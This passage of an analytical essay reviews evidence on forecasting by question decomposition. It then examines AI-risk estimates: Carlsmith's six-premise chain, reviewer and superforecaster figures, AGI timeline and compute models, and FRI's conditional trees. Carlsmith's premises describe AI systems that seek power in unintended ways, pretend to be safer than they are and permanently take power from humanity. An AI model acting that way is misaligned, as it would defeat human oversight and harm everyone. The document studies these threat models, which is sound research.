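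Kleinmuntz and colleagues think this happened because the formula averages out random response error. Someone who says 60% on Monday and 70% on Thursday, having learned nothing in between, has an error of this kind. Suppose the student gives the related event a probability *w*, and gives the answer a probability *a* if the event is true and *b* if it is false. If each of these three numbers has an independent random error of typical size *s*, the combined estimate has a typical error of about

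*s* × √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + (*a* − *b*)²).

With *w* at 50%, *a* at 70% and *b* at 30%, the random error is 0.81*s*, about a fifth lower than for a direct answer. But with *a* at 90% and *b* at 10%, it is 1.07*s*, slightly worse than a direct answer. A very lopsided split also helps little. With *w* at 90%, *a* at 70% and *b* at 30%, the error is 0.99*s*, because one number gets nearly all the weight.

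The more a related event tells the student about the answer, with *a* and *b* further apart, the less it reduces the noise. If noise were the only problem, it would be simpler to ask the original question three times and average the answers, which would bring the error down to 0.58*s* if they were independent. In practice they wouldn't be, since people remember what they said a few minutes ago. Asking about a related event may be useful partly because it makes people think afresh.

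*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* had already derived, before the experiment, how the random error of a combined estimate depends on its components. Earlier analyses of how many scenarios to use assumed that people would judge each scenario equally precisely regardless of the number. In *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997), Andradottir and Bier called this assumption unreasonable and, for some of the quantities involved, mathematically impossible. They replaced it with models in which precision changes with the number of scenarios. Depending on the model, decomposition was always worthwhile, never worthwhile, or worthwhile only near the best number of scenarios.

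Averaging explains some of the null results well. It can't remove a bias that all the components share, or one that the method itself introduces, like the overestimates in Henrion's experiment. A chain multiplies its estimates instead of averaging them, so Kleinmuntz and colleagues' explanation gives no reason to expect a gain from one.

In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988), 36 people forecast real events. For combinations of events, they estimated the probability directly and also gave the marginal and conditional probabilities from which it could be calculated. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at discriminating between what happened and what didn't.

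Wright and colleagues expected compound events to be harder to forecast directly than simple ones, since that difficulty is the reason for breaking them up, but they found very little difference. They had only 36 participants, all untrained, so they could have missed a modest benefit from decomposition, but they probably would have seen a large one.

Kleinmuntz and colleagues' second explanation is that conditioning makes people's probabilities less extreme. This helps when people are overconfident. It could hurt when the true probability is close to zero, because raising a correct estimate of 0.1% to 5% makes it fifty times too high.

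Dividing the future into scenarios can introduce a bias. Fox and Clemen showed in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people's probabilities drift towards an equal share for each event on the list they are given. People are drawn towards 50% each when they weigh two scenarios and 20% each when they weigh five. Whoever writes the scenarios therefore influences the probabilities people assign to them.

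### Forecasts of real events

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment, held in Spain in April 2019, in which 96 people forecast events in the following thirty days. Their pay depended partly on their accuracy. The three questions were whether the British prime minister Theresa May would call an election, whether the head of Coca-Cola would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition.

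Participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the decision-maker would act, and the actual chance of success if the decision-maker did act. For example, someone might think that May would want a 60% chance of success before calling an election and that she had a 40% chance. The researchers turned these answers into forecasts using four rules. The first treats May as perfectly consistent, so it gives a 0% chance of an election in this example. The second divides the actual chance by the sum of the two numbers, which gives 40%. The third, a logit rule from economics, gives 45%. The fourth moves the forecast closer to 50% the less the participant claimed to know about the subject.

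The first rule produced worse Brier scores than the direct forecasts, and the other three produced better ones. None of the four rules did well, since about half of the recomposed forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Most of the improvement was among participants whose direct forecasts had been poor, while the best forecasters' scores generally got worse.

That pattern suggests that the gain comes largely from moving forecasts towards the middle. The logit rule can't produce anything below 27% or above 73%, so it protects people from confident mistakes whether or not they have thought sensibly about May's motives. Comparing it with direct forecasts moved towards 50% by a similar amount would have been a stronger test. The 288 answers also concern only three outcomes, so a rule could look good because it happened to suit those three. The logit rule would also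 be useless for forecasting a rare event, because it can't go below 27%.

Gomez and colleagues also asked participants for the direct probability again at the end. Most participants (69%) kept their original answer. Among the revised answers, the Brier score improved by a fair amount, 0.05 on average. But everyone had done the decomposition exercise, so the experiment can't show whether reconsidering without it would have helped as much.

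Forecasters' written explanations provide a different kind of evidence. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used language models to grade 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project for sixty patterns of reasoning. One of these is the "Fermi breakdown", which means estimating an unfamiliar quantity from simple parts. A composite of all sixty patterns had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season.

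The composite combines decomposition with base rates, open-mindedness, attention to deadlines and much else, so it doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition. No one randomly assigned forecasters to break questions down either, so careful people may both decompose more and forecast better for other reasons. Karvetski and colleagues report that human ratings of the same kind of explanation had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of its length, although length was almost unrelated to the forecast's accuracy. A forecast in six numbered steps is likely to be longer than a one-line guess, so readers may give it more credit than it deserves.

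### A disputed literature

niplav went looking for evidence that multiplying conditional probabilities improves forecasts and found so little that the resulting review carries the title *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*. Its main source is a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised by how few researchers had compared decomposition with a control group. Two of the successes they found concern time series, such as monthly sales. In one, people forecast better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random component separately. In the other, they did better when they estimated the effect of each special event separately instead of judging the combined effect. niplav objects that this has little in common with multiplying probabilities for a yes-or-no question, which seems right.

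Lawrence and colleagues say that many other proposals rest on "an act of faith" that breaking a task down must improve accuracy, or on the fact that it leaves a record others can inspect. The works they list include Bunn and Salo (1995), *Decomposition in the assessment of judgemental probability forecasts*. A record of the breakdown helps readers see where they disagree with a forecaster, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Lawrence and colleagues also cite a warning by Paul Goodwin and George Wright that accuracy may fall when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when answering many questions tires people.

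An earlier version of niplav's review was titled *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, but niplav changed the title after a reader pointed out that the evidence against decomposition was just as weak. The review could have gone a little further, since the passage it quotes from Lawrence and colleagues leaves out the business students' 32 questions and Wright's compound forecasts. Both are closer to niplav's question than the time series are, though only one favours decomposition.

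Some critics thought it was too broad to ask whether decomposition helps in general. One wrote that it obviously helps with estimating the mass of the Earth, so research should find out which splits help. Another cited sports betting, where it is natural to forecast the winner of the World Cup by working out a team's chance in each match. These chances form a real chain of conditional probabilities, and bookmakers can estimate each link from a long record of matches. A third reader recalled that decomposition is among Tetlock's "commandments" for superforecasters, then found that the experiment they had in mind hadn't tested those commandments. The benefit of the Good Judgment Project's training therefore can't be credited to decomposition alone.

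The most damaging comment was that people who have to split a question will, on average, think about it for longer, so even a positive result might only show that thinking longer helps. Another reader worried that someone else's list of sub-questions could use up time that a forecaster would have spent on better ones of their own. In Henrion's experiment, participants who chose their own components did no better than those who used the experimenters'. niplav, who became more favourable to decomposition after a small test with a language model, now guesses that decomposition does push forecasts towards zero but that the extra thought more than makes up for it.

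The review proposes a simple experiment to test whether decomposition improves forecasts. Four forecasters would spend twenty minutes on each question, with decomposition assigned at random, and could produce 70 forecasts in about six hours. Fixing the time is a good way to control for effort, but 70 forecasts are far too few. If Brier scores have a standard deviation of about 0.25 from one forecast to the next, the difference between two groups of 35 would have a standard error of 0.06, which is larger than the improvement of 0.05 that Gomez and colleagues saw after reflection. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the experiment would need nearly 800 forecasts, or about 65 hours from each forecaster. Having different people forecast the same questions, some with decomposition and some without, would reduce this somewhat.

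### From almanacs to rare events

All of these tasks are very different from forecasting a one-off catastrophe decades ahead. The almanac questions had known answers, and the real forecasts were resolved soon enough for the researchers to score them. The questions were also split into few parts. The business students judged one related event, and Gomez's participants judged two quantities, while an argument about AI may have six or more steps, each conditional on developments that no one has seen.

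Decomposition worked best for large quantities, and those results don't carry over easily to small probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that people make the opposite mistake with very small numbers and guess too high. They give the example of an American's chance of dying from botulism in the next year, about one in 100 million, but their experiment included no question of this kind. If they are right, a direct guess at a remote danger will usually be too high, and splitting the question into steps may bring the estimate down towards the truth.

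A chain of cautious estimates also lowers the answer when the danger is likely. With botulism, a researcher can look up the death rate to see whether the exercise has corrected an error or introduced one. No such figure exists for an AI catastrophe, so a forecaster whose estimate falls from 10% to 1% after a six-step exercise can't tell which happened from the fall alone.

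## AI risk estimates built by multiplying premises

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's estimate, the one Soares criticised, is a good case for seeing how a chain behaves in practice, because many other people have put their own numbers on the same steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers one kind of disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems with the wrong goals and those systems permanently take power from humanity. He split it into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each has a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true:

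1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power (such as science, military strategy and persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with more power (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
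4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65%).
5. They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe, which for Carlsmith means a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Carlsmith's doubts about the second premise came mainly from the possibility that planning is less useful than it seems, so that collections of specialised systems perform most tasks. On the third, he thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, but that a system could also pretend to be safer than it was. The fourth and fifth depend on how people respond to early failures. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith thought the world might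 well respond effectively after a shock of that size.

He didn't trust the total much. It ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A version with three premises also gave about 5%, but this reassured him little because he had grown so used to the six-premise version.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The notes announcing the change give neither reasons nor new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which step he had changed his mind about, even though one of the main attractions of a chain is that it can show this. He need not have changed any single premise by much, since raising the first five to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% would be enough to double the total.

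By late 2026, companies were building and selling AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. This is some evidence for the second premise, because it weakens the worry that planning would have little use. No AI system had caused anything close to $1 trillion of damage, but that is little evidence against the fourth premise, which concerns more capable systems and runs to 2070. The fifth and sixth premises can't be judged at all.

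### Twelve reviewers

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's work, two of them anonymously. Their questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for only "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim", so the numbers are rough. Ten of the reviewers gave figures for at least five of the six premises:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
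| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
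| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares, who used the three-premise version, said more than 77%. The other anonymous reviewer said less than 0.001%. The highest and lowest of the twelve answers differ by a factor of nearly four million, and the median is a little under 3%.

Estimating each premise separately shows where people with the same total disagree. David Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both ended up at 2%, for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070, but thought they would very probably do great damage if people built them and they were hard to align. The anonymous reviewer was confident that the systems would be possible and hard to align, but expected warnings and corrections to prevent a trillion-dollar failure.

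Eli Lifland's estimate of the overall risk is about 74 times Ben Garfinkel's. Lifland assigns a higher probability to each of the six premises, but never by more than a factor of five. At least one of them must be making several errors in the same direction, which is when multiplying premises gives the least accurate results.

Daniel Kokotajlo's answers to the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Reviewers didn't have to calculate their overall estimates from their premises, and he had raised concerns about the multiple-stage fallacy. For the nine reviewers in the table who gave all six numbers, the median answers to the premises multiply to nearly 10%, but their median overall estimate is 3.5%.

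### Superforecasters on the same premises

Open Philanthropy then recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, to have superforecasters review the argument. Some were also AI experts. The superforecasters first answered alone, then posted their forecasts on a shared platform where they could challenge each other and other superforecasters joined in. A final round of updates followed in May 2023, and the published figures are the medians of everyone's last forecast.

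| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, product so far | Superforecasters, product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Hard to align | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

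The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises. Multiplying the first four premises gives both sides roughly a one-in-ten chance that misaligned AI would do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Nearly all of the difference between their final estimates comes from the remaining premises, which cover what happens after that damage, and the fifth premise alone accounts for a factor of eight.

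Soares also differs from Carlsmith most at a similar point, but his estimate is higher. He gave the three premises in the shorter version 85%, 95% and 95%, against Carlsmith's 65%, 35% and 20%. The widest gap is on whether misaligned systems, once in use, would disempower humanity. Soares expected governments and companies to respond badly to warnings, and he thought few systems would be capable enough to cause a major disaster yet weak enough for people to stop afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought rival AI systems and control over computing power would help keep a dangerous system in check, so correction would be fairly easy unless AI progress was sudden or many systems deceived people together. Evidence about recovery after serious failures would help settle the dispute more than another forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

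The superforecasters' median probability that all six premises are true was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The gap could be an instance of the multiple-stage fallacy, or it could arise only because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. The medians alone aren't enough to determine which.

On separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe, though over a much longer period than the premises cover and by any route. They also gave 80% for the systems in the first premise by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

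Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to forecasters who have little track record on long-term questions. He also regarded the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record matters little. Using his 95% for that premise instead of their 40% would raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is still a tenth of his.

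Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, studied the same argument and gave a much higher estimate. Most members had read at least Carlsmith's report, and the group discussed it section by section over several weeks. They put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. Their question was broader and had a later deadline. The group had also recruited some members through social connections, which tilted it towards effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

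### Routes outside the chain

Soares thought even 77% was too low, partly because a disaster could happen without all the premises being true. His main example in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* is a system that nobody considers attractive to use but that someone releases by accident. He also allowed for strange, unforeseen events that would make one of Carlsmith's premises false.

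Carlsmith had already conceded that the product of his premises' probabilities was a lower bound, because people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, or because a system outside his definition might seek power. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases. He still thought the six premises captured his main uncertainties, and he would be far less worried if he learned that one of them was false.

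Whether that answer is good enough depends on the average risk in futures where at least one premise is false, which he didn't estimate separately. His figures imply a 95% chance of such a future. An average risk of 1% to 2% in those futures would add the one or two percentage points he allowed. If the average were 10%, the total would be nearly 15%, and multiplying the premises would have left out most of the risk. Soares's disagreement with him is partly about this remaining risk, which forecasters barely consider when they spend their time on the premises.

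The wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's chain of premises with Soares's disjunctive view of the danger. Lifland similarly thought Carlsmith's report should have asked what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, because asking how to avoid one disaster makes it easy to underrate the problem of having many developers.

In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied to such objections that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many conditions it depends on. But that doesn't reduce the risk from scenarios his premises don't cover. His total also leaves out disasters in which people use powerful AI against each other. Lifland, who gave Carlsmith's scenario a 30% probability, put the probability of existential catastrophe through AI by any route at 35% to 40%.

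### A ten-step forecast of transformative AI

The first premise in a chain about AI risk is usually about timing, and forecasters have built chains to estimate timing alone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, which they entered in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. Under the contest's demanding definition, AI had to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean $25 an hour, including any robot bodies.

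| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
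| No derailment by economic depression | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The lowest factor, the 16%, rests on a comparison with the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in fifteen years. That leaves a gap of about 1,000-fold, so AGI could meet the price only if it needed roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation. They gave an 80% chance that its needs would be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction, a range that includes this possibility.

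They knew the objections to chains and answered two of them, saying that their steps were general enough to cover many routes to AGI and that they had properly conditioned the later steps on the earlier ones. For example, they assumed much faster construction of chip factories, and a higher risk of war, than they would have if AGI were not on the way. They invited readers to substitute their own numbers but warned that it would be hard to get above 10%, and conceded that "the difficulty is by construction". The ten steps would have to average 79% to reach 10%, and 92% to reach the judges' upper figure of 45%.

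The conditioning is incomplete, however. The estimate for a depression assumes about twenty years in which one could occur. If the technical steps were finished by 2033, a depression in 2038 could no longer prevent them, so the chance of derailment should depend on how early those steps succeed. Correcting for this could raise the forecast only to about 1%, which is the product of the first five steps with no chance of derailment.

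Three and a half years later, no step has clearly succeeded or failed. AI systems can't yet do nearly all human work at any price, so the first four steps remain open. Technology companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in data centres, which makes the fifth more likely. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AGI might need anywhere from 100,000 silicon wafers, which would be easy to make, to a billion, which would be nearly impossible, and nobody yet knows which figure is closer. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI development, but most of the period is still to come. If the yearly risk is constant, getting this far without a derailing war raises their 70% chance of avoiding one to only about 74%.

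The forecast also doesn't set an upper limit on the risk of catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves point out that a superhuman system designing a weapon would need to succeed only once, so its hourly cost wouldn't matter.

### Tournament forecasts in a compute model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a model that splits a quantity instead of a probability. It estimates when a developer will be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI. In simplified form, the computation available in year *t* is

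*C*(*t*) = spending × operations per dollar × gains from better algorithms.

The chance that *C*(*t*) is enough is the share of Cotra's range of possible requirements that lies below it. She based the range on several comparisons with biology, including the brain.

Some questions in the 2022 existential-risk tournament resembled the inputs to this formula. For *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to put the superforecasters' median answers into the model, keeping Cotra's range of requirements. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

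| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance of having enough computation by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090. Cotra's own median had been 2050, and she brought it forward to 2040 in 2022. The growth of spending made the most difference. Over 25 years, a doubling time of 2.5 years gives a thousandfold increase, while one of 8.4 years gives an eightfold increase. (Cotra assumed that growth would eventually slow and capped spending at 1% of GDP.)

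Some of the differences come from how the questions were worded. Cotra allowed for the bulk discounts that large companies get on chips, whereas the tournament's question was about retail prices. The tournament's question about algorithms covered a single image-recognition test, where progress is probably easier than in general-purpose AI.

By 2023 some of the inputs were wrong. Estimates from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, showed that both Cotra and the superforecasters had set operations per dollar too low, though Cotra was closer. The largest training run had already cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024, but Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 was still more than ten times Epoch's estimate. The superforecasters should have had the easier task, because they forecast later than Cotra and for an earlier date.

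Their long-run spending forecast looks even worse. It starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years, so the largest training run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. That is very hard to believe given how much companies were investing by late 2026, and a higher figure would make the median earlier than 2090. The price and efficiency trends run for decades, so a few years of data can't confirm or refute them.

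Here, splitting the question raised the estimate. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but in a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. The survey defined transformative AI as world output rising by more than 15% in a year, which enough computation doesn't guarantee. The forecasters' comments also suggest that many would have rejected Cotra's assumptions. But their direct answers weren't a reliable standard either, because the median superforecaster gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, lower than the 3.75% for 2070, even though the later deadline includes the earlier one.

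The tournament didn't ask how much computation transformative AI would need, so there is no forecast to compare with the most important input. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a similar model from Epoch, which estimates the requirement from trends in how AI systems improve with scale instead of from biology. With its default inputs, which extend past trends, Epoch's model gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median arrival date of 2036. Hadshar notes that if the true requirement is low enough, even the slow growth in spending and hardware that the superforecasters predicted is consistent with transformative AI arriving very soon.

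## Early indicators chosen through conditional trees

Most steps in a chain such as Carlsmith's will stay unresolved for decades, so they give little guidance on what to watch for in the meantime. From May 2022 to October 2023, FRI looked for nearer events that would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its results.

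A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of one event depends on others. Each node is an event with a date, and each link gives the factor by which that event raises or lowers the probability of later events. Every branch of FRI's trees ended at the same "ultimate question" of whether AI will cause human extinction (as defined in the XPT) before 2100.

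### From an interview to a question

FRI interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, each for about an hour. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction. They then thought of events that could happen by about 2030, were at least 10% likely, and would raise their estimate a lot. They picked the best one and said what their estimate would be if it happened. The interviewer repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, so the tree traced one path of increasing risk. If the first estimate was already very high, the interviewer might ask for events that would lower it. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

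FRI's staff turned the answers into 75 questions with rules for resolving them. One expert had suggested a "warning shot" in which AI takes away many people's control over some administrative part of their lives, and society responds badly. The finished question leaves out society's response. It resolves "yes" if any of five things happens in some country by 2030, such as AI systems keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or restricting internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months.

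Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and FRI used their answers to help choose a shortlist. The superforecasters later spent about twenty minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also took part, but each answered only three or six of the questions, chosen at random.

The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. Every superforecaster gave a probability below 1%, and all but one of the experts gave 5% or above. Because the study had no worried superforecasters or unworried experts, it can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from the effect of being worried.

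### Measuring what an answer is worth

An indicator is useful if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 5% probability. She thinks an indicator has a 20% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 15%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen must then be 2.5%, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. Her forecast has a 20% chance of rising by 10 percentage points and an 80% chance of falling by 2.5, so the average size of the change is 4 points.

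McCaslin and colleagues used a different measure of the value of information. For an ultimate question *U* and an indicator *C*, it is

VOI = *P*(*C*) × *D*(*P*(*U* | *C*), *P*(*U*)) + *P*(not *C*) × *D*(*P*(*U* | not *C*), *P*(*U*)),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

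Someone who is nearly certain has little left to learn, so her VOI can't be large. To compare people with different starting points, McCaslin and colleagues divided each person's VOI by the value of learning the answer to the ultimate question itself, which is

−*P*(*U*) log *P*(*U*) − (1 − *P*(*U*)) log(1 − *P*(*U*)).

The result is a percentage of the maximum. An indicator scores 0% if it gives a forecaster no information and 100% if it settles the ultimate question. In the example above, with natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.070 if the indicator happens and 0.008 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives a total of 0.020, which is about 10% of the maximum of 0.199.

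This measure gives more weight to rare, dramatic events than the average change does. An indicator with a 4% chance of happening that would raise the same forecaster's estimate from 5% to 55% also has an average change of 4 points, but it scores 22% on this measure.

### Which questions scored highest

The table shows some of the results. The scores are average percentages of the maximum.

| Indicator and deadline | Superforecasters' probability | Score, superforecasters | Score, experts |
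|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an AI system after it seeks power, 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
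| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap, 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High spending on AI, alignment looks hard, little political attention to safety, 2070 | 38% | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists, 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match graduate students in an exam, 2040 | 53% | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI buys goods and services on its own, 2030 | 35% | 0.02% | 0.98% |

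Each of the superforecasters' top two questions ranked that high because of one person's answer. For the second question, which McCaslin and colleagues call "administrative disempowerment", one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. This means half of the extinction risk in that person's forecast came from cases where the event happens. The answer scored 25%, although the average change in the forecast was only 0.1 percentage points. The other seven superforecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%.

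McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is reasonable, but the same person had scored the same question at only 1.8% in the one-minute round two months earlier. Scores for the 2030 questions had a correlation of only 0.03 between the two rounds. Every superforecaster had rated revenue from deep learning as worthless as an indicator in the quick round, yet it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer one. More thought may have improved the answers, but a ranking that changes this much is weak guidance on what to monitor. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant in either group.

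Both groups ranked administrative disempowerment first among the 2030 questions. Otherwise, the superforecasters mostly preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts also found questions about alignment and advanced capabilities very informative. The groups disagreed most about how the absence of aligned AGI in 2070 would affect the risk of extinction. Experts would raise their estimates by half on average, and superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed a world without aligned AGI would have no AGI at all, which also counts as "yes" under the question's rules.

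The experts also expected to learn far more from the later questions, which averaged 5.9% of the maximum, than from those resolving by 2030, which averaged 0.63%. The difference was statistically significant and suggests that early warning signs are unlikely to settle the argument soon. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar result in its debates between worried and sceptical participants, where one of the best 2030 questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

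One reader of the study was surprised that experts would nearly double their extinction estimates after administrative disempowerment. Such an event might show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts may not have expected this kind of harm to provoke a useful response. In the institute's debates, which included many of the same people, the worried side said a series of deadly warning shots would lower their estimates. An indicator can therefore raise or lower estimates of risk, depending on the harm it describes and the response people expect.

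### Comparison with forecasting platforms

FRI also asked the superforecasters about ten popular AI questions from Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities, and Manifold, where they bet with play money. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than any of those ten. Among questions resolving by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). The ratio for later questions was eleven, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

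Even without the answer from the superforecaster who scored 25%, the 2030 interview questions are about six times as informative as the platform questions. But the platform questions were a weak comparison, because FRI chose them for their popularity. They included whether a language model will beat a chess grandmaster and whether AI will be able to make a good full-length film, which people enjoy forecasting for their own sake. Most of the interview questions had also passed a first round of selection, partly by the same superforecasters, although that round predicted the later scores poorly.

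The study therefore shows that people who set out to write informative questions can do better than people who didn't, but not that they need 24 interviews to do it. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a contest at the Manifest forecasting conference in 2023. Half the room wrote indicator questions about a distant outcome, such as the share of married couples worldwide who will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged the questions without knowing who had written them. On average, the judges found questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, more informative than the participants' questions. The contest was tiny, but language models have improved greatly since, so a repeat with more participants would be worthwhile.

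### What the scores measure

All of these scores measure how much forecasters think they would learn from an answer, so someone with a mistaken theory of AI risk will rate the questions that follow from it as very informative. FRI did not test whether drawing a tree makes anyone's forecasts more accurate.

Even the forecasters' reports about their own beliefs may be wrong. Many at first gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their overall estimate. For example, if someone gives an indicator a 20% chance of happening, and extinction a 10% chance if it does, their overall estimate of extinction must be at least 2%, so it can't be 1%. The researchers asked people to correct such answers, but the corrected answers may still not reflect what they believe.

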